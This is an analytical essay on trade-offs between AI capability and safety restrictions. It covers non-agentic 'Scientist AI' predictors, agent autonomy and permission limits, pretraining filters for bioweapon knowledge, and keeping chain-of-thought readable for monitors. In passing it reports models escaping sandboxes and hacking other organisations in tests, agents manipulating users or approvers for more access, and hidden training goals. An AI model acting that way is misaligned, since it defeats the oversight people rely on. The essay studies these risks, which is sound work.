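*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents building AI that does not pursue goals of its own as the cautious way to develop AI. "Following the precautionary principle", it argues that there is a strong need for "safer, yet still useful, alternatives" to agents. Because the alternatives must be "still useful", the argument depends partly on how much capability they keep.

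### Why training should not produce hidden goals

A predictor might still acquire a goal by accident during training. Bengio and colleagues put an upper limit on the chance of this:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

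They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

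The assumption of independence is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the real share could be far larger. A predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason. The number of errors matters much less if they have a common cause, just as the number of safeguards matters much less if the same trick defeats them all.

C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful results. The paper's example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with the published forecast affecting the direction. A predictor that met the invariance condition perfectly would have to treat up and down as mirror images, so it could not steer the number to 5 from both above and below. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. How much the condition protects in the real world depends on how many such symmetries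 exist there, which the paper leaves open.

Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those that perform about equally well. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove that R is small. The argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, so the residual harm still includes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and harm from any agent that someone builds from the predictor.

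### What LawZero had built by late 2026

By November 2026, LawZero had published a design and a mathematical argument but had not demonstrated a working Scientist AI. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The 2026 paper lists what the relabelling software must do but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves tests of its main assumptions to later work.

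LawZero has run experiments on other organisations' language models, from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Its researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. This matters for safety because a model that can detect such changes might be able to tell when someone is training it. But the experiments are evidence about a problem with existing models, and don't show that a Scientist AI would avoid it.

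Canada and Germany are greatly increasing the project's funding by providing C$300 million for researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate aim as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

### What people would give up

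A Scientist AI could still do much of what people want from AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system can suggest hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency. A medical researcher could ask which of 50 compounds is most likely to work, test it in the laboratory, then give the system the result and ask again.

The main loss is the ability to do long jobs in which each step depends on the last and nobody wants to supervise every step. Such jobs have quickly become valuable. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, described using AI agents to port its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Reading that many lines at one per second, eight hours a day, would take a person nearly 19 days.

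A predictor could have estimated whether each converted piece of code did the same thing as the original. People would still have had to write the code, run the tests and fix the failures. Bun is a single case, and porting suits agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. Even so, the case suggests that a ban on agents would cause a large loss in software, larger than it would have a year or two earlier.

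LawZero claims that its approach involves "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Even if that is true, there may still be a capability loss, because a predictor can be as accurate as any agent and still leave the work for someone else to do.

### Whether restricted systems can compete

Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems which only give advice will lose to agents. Branwen's economic reason is that a person who has to read and carry out every recommendation becomes the slowest and most expensive part of the process, so a competitor will save money by letting the AI act. The other reason is that agents should be better at learning, because a system that can take actions can choose which data to study, which calculations to run and when to look something up. A developer who forbids actions may therefore end up with a system that is less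 intelligent as well as less convenient.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* answers the point about learning by proposing to use the system's probabilities to design experiments. An experiment helps to decide between two theories when they predict different results, and ordinary code can pick out such experiments, so no agent has to be trained to find them. This keeps some of the advantage Branwen describes. The code still selects actions for a purpose, but that purpose is written down where people can inspect it.

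The economic point is harder to answer, and the Scientist AI proposal partly accepts it. If society builds powerful agents anyway, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposes would cause various harms, and a guardrail would block the action if the risk was too high. Agents could then keep doing long jobs, and the capability loss would come mainly from the resources spent on checking and from safe actions blocked by mistake.

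The longer a job is, the more likely a guardrail is to interrupt it by wrongly blocking a safe action. Suppose a job takes 1,000 actions, all of them safe. If the guardrail has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly blocking each action, the job has a 37% chance of finishing without interruption. If it has a 1 in 100 chance, the job's chance of finishing without interruption falls to about 1 in 23,000. A person could review each blocked action, but that would bring back some of the delay that agents were supposed to remove.

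Small risks also add up over a long job, as they do over a series of releases. If each of 1,000 actions raised the odds of a catastrophe by 1%, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold, for example from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the steps. But a longer job would then have a smaller allowance for each step, so the guardrail would block more steps.

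TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the checker must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. That would mean training it on the same scale as the leading commercial systems. C$300 million may not pay for that, but a successful small version could persuade companies or governments to fund a larger one.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

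Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting what happened. A short program could automate this. In a forum post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, its authors acknowledge the problem and propose to deal with it through guardrails, security around the system, and law. These measures could work while the developer controls access to the predictor, but someone who stole a copy could run it without the guardrails.

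A commenter on the post argued that the distinction between agents and other systems is too sharp, because a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its top-rated move as its choice. The commenter also suggested that several models of the world might fit the data equally well, so a superintelligent system could influence people by choosing among them, without giving an answer that anyone could show to be wrong.

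Another participant replied that the danger is a matter of degree and depends on training. A system trained over several years to raise a company's share price, making many decisions a second, would almost certainly become a powerful agent. One trained only on whether its immediate answers were right would be much less likely to. LawZero now also treats agency as a matter of degree. Its later overview divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (means of affecting the world), and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

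The two objections partly cancel out because both depend on how well a predictor can be turned into an agent. If anyone can easily turn one into an excellent agent, a company that starts with a predictor gives up little capability and should be able to compete, but the restriction also prevents little misuse. If the conversion works badly, the company loses more capability and the restriction prevents more misuse. In either case, a converted predictor would at least have a goal that somebody chose and wrote down. Whether it could also have a hidden goal depends on the unproven argument about training.

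### Levels of autonomy

A developer can build something between a predictor and an unlimited agent by deciding how much the AI system controls. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, described five levels of control in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out, and at the third it decides which functions to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, it also decides whether to continue with another step. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

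Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises as users give up more control, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. This would still allow many useful agents, such as one that searches several databases and stops when it has enough information. But coding agents routinely write and run new code, and a ban that covered all of them would forbid work like the Bun port. Most of that work could continue if the ban covered only agents that can go beyond limits set by people, though there would still be disagreement about what those limits should be.

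In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes building "Tool AI" and avoiding systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also adopted these three properties. A Scientist AI would be general and intelligent but have no autonomy. Aguirre considers systems with one of the properties the least problematic, and thinks those with two have wider uses but need serious effort to manage.

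The framework lets designers choose which capability to give up. A company that wants software ported could keep the agent autonomous and intelligent but train it only for programming. The agent would then be less able to manipulate its users or plan a fraud, though its programming skill might still make it good at breaking into computers.

Aguirre expects the overall loss to be small, but he admits that cures for diseases would take longer without the full combination, and calls this "a real cost". He replies that if full AGI has some unique benefit, almost everyone can still enjoy it once it is safe. This reply leaves out the people who would die during the wait, whose deaths Bostrom counts.

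### Limits on what an agent can reach and do

An agent's level of autonomy is a poor guide to the damage it could do. A fully autonomous agent in a sealed test environment may be less dangerous than a simple one with access to a company's bank account. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend controlling an agent's surroundings: where people use it, what affordances it has, and what it is permitted to do with them. They prefer this approach partly because researchers still understand too little about which of a model's abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control.

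The main rule for permissions in this approach is least privilege, an old principle of computer security under which a program gets only the access it needs for its task. An agent that ports software needs a copy of the code and a place to run tests. It doesn't need the company's customer records or the power to publish the finished program. Removing that access would make the agent almost no less useful here, because a person could publish the program afterward.

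*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) offers a way to find permissions that an agent can do without. In one hypothetical example, an AI assistant has 11 pages of notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no security marking. An analyst with a lower, "secret" clearance asks for a summary. The assistant could wrongly label all the unmarked lines as top secret, or it could leak them. The right response is to summarise the lines already marked as secret or below, and propose markings for the unmarked ones for a person to check.

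The method compares the permissions each response requires. Of the ten permissions, the wrong responses need two that the right one does not: permission to write new markings into the notes and permission to summarise unmarked lines. Removing both permissions prevents the mistakes and still allows the correct action. The only drawback is that the analyst waits longer for the unmarked material. This is an illustration, not a test of a real assistant, and the method can find only the dangers that somebody thought to include in the questions.

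Limits of this kind can fail, or people can gradually remove them. Be Giant reports that leading models have escaped their sandboxes during controlled tests and hacked into other organisations. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems may manipulate users into granting them more access, and that economic and strategic pressure will push organisations to grant it too. They think society will probably reach a point where AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They recommend emergency plans and constant monitoring, since an ordinary malfunction could then cause a disaster even if no AI had harmful goals.

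### Comparing the levels

The table compares the main options using invented figures. An agent without limits brings benefits worth 100 and has an expected harm of H. The third column gives the remaining benefits minus the residual harm.

| Design | Main capability loss | Net value | Best when H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without limits | None | 100 − H | Below 14 |
| Agent with limited access and permissions | Jobs that need wider access | 90 − 0.3H | 14 to 150 |
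| Agent that needs approval for each important action | Speed and unattended work | 60 − 0.1H | 150 to 375 |
| Predictor only | Long autonomous jobs | 30 − 0.02H | 375 to 1,500 |
| No system | Everything | 0 | Above 1,500 |

The sources of the residual harm also differ. With limited permissions, it comes mostly from agents that escape or do damage within their limits. Where people must approve each action, it comes from careless approvals or ones the agent obtained by deception. With a predictor, it comes mostly from misuse and honest mistakes, if the argument against hidden goals is correct. If that argument is wrong, the 2% in the table is too low. At 4%, the predictor would be the best choice only when H was between 500 and 750, and above 750 it would be better to have no system.

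Competition can change which design is better. If H is 500, a predictor is worth 20 and an agent that needs approval is worth 10. Suppose 10% of users would switch from the predictor to a rival's unlimited agent, but only 2% would switch from the agent that needs approval, because it is more useful than the predictor. If benefits and harm are proportional to the number of users, the predictor is then worth −22 and the agent that needs approval about 2. A ban on unlimited agents that applied to every developer would prevent this switching, and the predictor would again be the better choice.

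## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers can also restrict what a system knows without restricting its goals or autonomy. They usually target knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. This restriction is much narrower than a ban on agents or superintelligence, and researchers can measure part of the resulting capability loss by training the same model with and without the dangerous text. They know much less about how much harm the restriction prevents.

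### Filtering and unlearning

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of web pages, books and scientific papers. Filtering removes some of that text before pretraining starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this for biology.

O'Brien and colleagues began with research papers that experts had selected as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. A language model picked out technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, and a second check kept only those relevant to biological risk, leaving a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A program then searched every document in the training data for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and stayed in. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples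 to tell the stand-in papers from ordinary biology and other text. The program removed documents that the classifier scored above a cut-off. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms. The researchers then trained new models from scratch on the remaining text, repeating a little of it so that every model was trained on the same amount.

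Unlearning suppresses knowledge that a finished model already has. Circuit breaking, the method O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, scrambles the model's internal response to dangerous text while preserving its response to other text. Much of the knowledge seems to survive this. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of the dangerous topics.

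An advantage of unlearning over filtering is that a developer can test the finished model before deciding whether to remove knowledge from it. Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

### What the experiments found

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. On a multiple-choice test of the stand-in knowledge, accuracy fell from 43% to 35%, where guessing would score 25%. On a harder version, in which the model could not compare the answers, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about the level of chance. The average score on four general tests fell only slightly, from about 56% to 55.5%.

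Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 5%. The resulting model did about as badly on the hazardous questions, and its general average rose to 57.9%. Nearly all of that rise came from a seven-point gain on one reading test. Removing virology papers probably didn't cause that gain, so differences of a point or two between these models may mean very little. Using both the blocklist and the classifier throughout added 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

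Anthropic tested a filter that removes text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Performance on general knowledge, coding and prose did not drop significantly. The classifier that did best in preliminary tests was too expensive to run on all the data. Adding it as a second check made the filter useless, perhaps because the preliminary tests used artificial documents.

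Every filter misses some documents, and a capable model may learn a lot from a few. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have therefore tried to confine dangerous knowledge to parameters that they can delete later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reserves a small part of the model for the dangerous subject. On a text labelled as dangerous, training changes only the reserved part. On a text labelled as harmless, the method switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. An unlabelled dangerous text can change any part of the model, but in practice it mostly changes the reserved part, so a labelling mistake does less damage than it would with a filter.

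Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. At the same level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than one trained on filtered data. Training it to that level took about 6% more computation.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four subjects its own removable module: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run can then produce several versions of a model, including one that keeps virology for vetted researchers. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to make filtering more precise by removing single words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered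 model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering whole documents reduced the equivalent computing only about 30-fold, and it removed more knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

| Experiment | Largest model | Material removed or confined | Effect on that subject | Effect elsewhere | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
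| O'Brien and colleagues, stricter filter | 6.9 billion parameters | 8.4% to 9.4% of documents | Accuracy down from 43% to 35%, and from 36% to 24% on the harder test | Average down by half a point | Under 1% |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium", no figure given | No figure given | Accuracy down from 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant drop | No figure given |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology articles | Less biology than with a filter | Same level, reached more slowly | About 6% |
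| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Four subjects, about 1% of the text in the main test | Close to filtering | Small loss | One run instead of five |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | Equal to 7,000 times less computing | No noticeable drop | A small fraction |

In the 2026 experiments, Roland and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subject widened as the models grew, while performance on other subjects fell little. The language models in these experiments were no larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and all of them are tiny compared with the leading commercial models. If the trend continues up to that size, filtering will suppress more knowledge in the leading models, and honest users of that knowledge will also lose more.

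### Where the loss falls

An average score across many subjects can hide what specialists lose. One of the four general tests in *Deep Ignorance* covers 57 school and university subjects. If scores in four of them fell by 20 points each and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by only 1.4 points. The stricter filter lowered the actual average by 1.7 points, which could mean a slight loss in every subject or a severe loss in a few. O'Brien and colleagues also tested harmless biology separately, but they left out the virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap with the hazardous ones, so their results can't show what a virologist would lose.

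The blocklist includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine", "virological surveillance" and "memory B cells". On one set of test documents, it caught 98% of the stand-in papers, but more than half of the documents it caught were not stand-in papers. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a study of patients with hepatitis B, a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, and an article on combining antibiotics. It also removed a news report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had interrupted. Losing the basketball entry does almost no harm, but losing the hepatitis study makes the model less useful to people who treat or prevent disease. Chen and colleagues likewise found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt the model in ordinary chemistry and biology.

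Evo 2 is a biology model that learns from DNA and can help scientists interpret and design genomes from every domain of life. Its developers deliberately left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. A researcher who studies bacteria or human genes should notice little difference, but one who works on a measles vaccine or a cassava virus loses help with the virus they study. The rule excludes viruses by host rather than by danger, so it also removes harmless ones, including some that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Nobody knows how large the loss is, because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison.

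In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a related kind of model, which learns from protein sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, an ability that can help vaccine designers prepare for new variants but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much accuracy on viral proteins as the unfiltered ones, but 99% as much on other proteins.

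The loss was uneven even among viruses. It was large for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and close to zero for the family that includes influenza. Only six tests covered the first family and nine the second, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, much of the loss from this filter would have fallen on HIV researchers, and the filter would have done little to remove knowledge about influenza.

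Filtering can also cause political harm that a science test would not detect. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the same methods can remove a historical event or a viewpoint. Anyone who filters a public collection of text also changes the models that other developers train on it, perhaps without their knowledge. Such abuse would be easier to spot if companies disclosed what their filters remove, but they disclose very little. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from its open-weights model. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the leading companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

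### How much harm the knowledge adds

A filter can prevent only the harm that the model's knowledge would have added. People could try to make biological weapons long before language models existed, and most of the difficulty may be in laboratory work that people can't learn from text. The hazardous questions in these experiments test factual knowledge, so a drop in scores from 43% to 35% doesn't measure how many attacks would fail.

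A randomized trial that Hong and co-authors published in 2026 comes closer to measuring this. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and others with only the internet. Four of those with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the others (6.6%). By a standard calculation, this result is compatible with AI help reducing the chance of success by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it.

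The results for single tasks were more favourable to AI. Hong and co-authors estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval around this estimate was wide enough to include no benefit. Small gains on each task could compound over a whole project. If five tasks each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and success on one did not affect the others, completing all five would become 5.4 times as likely. The trial found no such increase, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a large effect.

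The trial also can't settle the question for later models. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying in May 2025 that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. A year later, models had overtaken experts with doctorates on some tests of biological and chemical skills that could be misused. Higher test scores don't prove that newer models would help a novice more in a laboratory, but a weak result for an older model can't rule it out. This is a particular problem for filtering, because the developer must decide whether to filter before training a new model, and any completed trial will have used an older one.

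### Knowledge from outside the model

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to hazardous questions, the models answered well. Circuit breaking made this harder, so it is a useful addition to filtering, but none of their defences withstood supplied text combined with further training. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. Filtering therefore helps most where the knowledge is hard to find or scattered across many sources.

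People with access to a model's weights can also teach it what the filter left out. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering resisted this much better than unlearning did. The resistance lasted through 10,000 steps of further training, compared with a few hundred at most for earlier methods. The absolute cost was still low. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all the lost performance of their largest protein model for less than $80 of computing. They used public data, though, and suitable material for a language model may be much harder to gather.

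This weakness also reduces the capability loss. If a university can spend $80 to retrain a filtered protein model on the viruses it studies, its researchers won't be without the model's help for long. The safeguard then depends on who can obtain the excluded data. A company that keeps its weights private can also let trusted users' versions look up the missing knowledge in a separate database.

Other methods might make relearning slower. *DETER* (2026) compares filtering with training a model against the unwanted subject during pretraining. In its largest model, with about a billion parameters, relearning medical text took about 20 times as much material after this training as after filtering, though the amount was small in both cases. The experiment used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous subjects, so it doesn't show that the advantage would hold for them.

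Removing a dangerous paragraph from a useful paper is better than removing the whole paper, but more precise filters cannot solve every dual-use problem, because sometimes the same fact can help make both a vaccine and a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. This makes the loss harder to limit, because removing a broad field also deprives honest users of more knowledge.

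### Whether a small average loss is enough

The low average loss in these experiments is a good reason to take filtering seriously, but it doesn't settle whether filtering is worthwhile. The losses fall on people whose work may prevent deaths, so in the terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the few good uses that a filter blocks may be unusually valuable. The harm avoided might also be close to zero.

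An invented example shows how much a filter's net benefit depends on the harm estimate. Suppose that, without AI, a biological attack causing $1 trillion of damage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A new open-weight model would multiply that chance by some factor. A broad filter would remove half of the increase and cost $60 million a year, mostly in lost medical research. A narrow filter would remove 30% of the increase and cost $10 million a year. This difference in effectiveness is roughly what Maiwald and colleagues found at 650 million parameters, where excluding 42 times as many proteins increased the effect on viral proteins by only 60%. The table gives the yearly net benefit of each filter.

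| The model multiplies the chance of an attack by | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | −$10 million | −$60 million |
| 1.4 | $2 million | −$40 million |
| 5.4 | $122 million | $160 million |

The narrow filter is worth having if the factor is above about 1.33, and the broad filter becomes the better choice above 3.5. The results of the trial by Hong and co-authors are consistent with all of these cases. But the narrow filter has a low false alarm cost, and leaving it out could be very expensive if the factor is 5.4. If the three rows are equally likely, the narrow filter gains an average of $38 million a year over no filter. The broad filter gains an average of only $20 million, because its greater protection does not make up for the extra loss.

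These results depend on the chance of an attack without AI, which is also a guess. If that chance were 1 in a million, the narrow filter would break even only if the model made an attack about 34 times as likely. By slowing vaccine research, the filter might also cause harm of the kind it is meant to prevent. If the model made an attack 1.4 times as likely, an increase of more than $2 million a year in the expected damage from natural epidemics would erase the filter's whole advantage.

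Filtering may not be worthwhile if a milder measure already prevents most of the added harm. A company that keeps its model's weights private can check the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Suppose these checks prevent 80% of the added harm, and the narrow filter would remove 30% of the rest. The filter is then worth using only if the model, without either safeguard, would multiply the chance of an attack by more than about 2.7. If the weights are published, users can switch the checks off, and the threshold returns to 1.33.

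## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Besides filtering, which restricts what a model knows, developers can restrict how a model reasons so that people can follow its steps towards an answer. This restriction doesn't remove any particular subject or skill, but it may make the model slower and more expensive to run.

### Written and latent reasoning

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, it passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, which transform them step by step. The number of steps it can take before producing a token is its depth. Even the leading models lack the depth to solve a complex problem in one go, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Since 2024, developers have therefore trained models to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought,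 and use them as notes. For example, a model asked for the price of 14 chairs at $35 each with a 10% discount might first write that the chairs cost $490, then that the discount is $49.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why people can usually read these notes. In a transformer, the standard design, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down, so any long calculation has to pass through the text. Because the model learned language from human writing, it tends to use words in their ordinary sense. A person or another program can then check the text for signs of harmful intentions.

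Latent reasoning keeps intermediate results as numbers, which nobody can read directly. Some latent designs replace the written steps entirely. Others, known as looped transformers or "recurrent depth", run some of the layers several times before producing each token. One example is Inkling 2 Mini, an open model that Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) explains that the model has 24 layers in four blocks of six and runs the two middle blocks three times, so each token passes through the equivalent of 48 layers. A looped model still writes out reasoning for hard problems, but it needs to write less.

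Under this restriction, developers avoid designs that move much of the reasoning into unreadable numbers and training that makes the written steps less informative. Google has some evidence that training can have this effect. Its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that the reasoning became less informative in a small experimental run that trained on it directly.

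### What the position paper asks for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* has 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. It recommends that developers create standard tests of monitorability, which here means how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour from its written reasoning. It also recommends that developers publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

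Korbak and colleagues recommend that a developer considering an unreadable design weigh the loss of monitorability and, if it releases the model, document the decision. They do not call for a ban on latent reasoning. If the reasoning becomes less readable during training, the developer might go back to an earlier saved version. Using a training method that makes the model behave much better but its reasoning slightly less readable may be justified. They also warn that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning could rule out better safety methods. Their proposal is close to weak precaution because it makes developers consider the danger without requiring them to prove a design safe.

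*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers one such test. A language model rates each piece of reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). Five models available in 2025 averaged at least 95% of the maximum on both scores when they solved difficult problems. Developers can compare later designs with these results, and the test is easy enough to repeat after each change.

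### What readable reasoning costs

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports, without naming the studies, that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. If that were true of a whole product, a readable version would cost two to ten times as much to run. The figures for one commercial model are much more modest. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.4 by running 28 layers of an existing model twice. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, this reduced the number of reasoning tokens by 10–14% on some tests. The second pass also takes computing, so the net saving could be smaller or zero.

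Looping has a clearer advantage in memory. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory and therefore running on cheaper hardware.

Designs that replace written steps entirely with latent reasoning can still be less accurate. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared versions of a small, billion-parameter model. On school mathematics problems, it got 62% right with written reasoning, about 56% with latent reasoning and 26% with neither. On common-sense questions, latent reasoning did slightly better than written reasoning, but answering immediately did best. For models of this kind, giving up latent reasoning saves no computing, but it doesn't reduce accuracy on the problems where reasoning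 helps most.

OpenAI found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. According to Inc. Russia, the small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing. OpenAI's researchers call this extra computing the "monitorability tax".

Suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, while a small one costs $3 per million and uses 10,000. The large model's answer costs 2 cents and the small model's costs 3 cents, so the tax is 50%. A company that handles a million questions a day would pay an extra $10,000 a day. Even if the small model produced tokens twice as fast, its users would wait two and a half times as long. The longer wait would matter for a telephone assistant, but it might not for a report due the next morning.

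Developers can also save money by training a model to reason more briefly, but this tends to remove steps that a reader needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in this way. Its average score for legibility and coverage on advanced science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its final answer easier to predict, which recovered 56% of the lost readability and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost readability and kept 73% of the saving. The compromise works better for some tasks than for others, but it is better than having to choose between the whole saving and full readability.

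Some training improves readability as a side effect. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied ordinary training that rewards a model only for correct answers and proper formatting. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether a planted hint had changed the answer. The table shows the average improvement for two small models.

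| Training material | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following tasks | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All subjects together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early in training, and its size depended on the training material. More capable models were not consistently easier to monitor. Adding a final stage of instruction-following tasks raised the larger model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64 but took another 600 steps. The models had only 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models. Still, they suggest that a developer should try different training material before turning to a more expensive remedy.

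### Astra and the models that followed

The trade-off between capability and readability became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. Press reports had revealed that Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes preserving monitorability as "a core goal of the research program". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the position paper, said the company had limited the recurrence to keep the reasoning legible. He put Astra's depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

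Even so, Astra can do much more than other models without writing anything down. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task with no written steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded 20% of the time, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time.

Looping is probably only part of the reason that models' reasoning is becoming less readable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better initial training also improves unwritten reasoning. They expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. Giving up looping would therefore preserve only some of the readability being lost, which reduces the benefit of the restriction.

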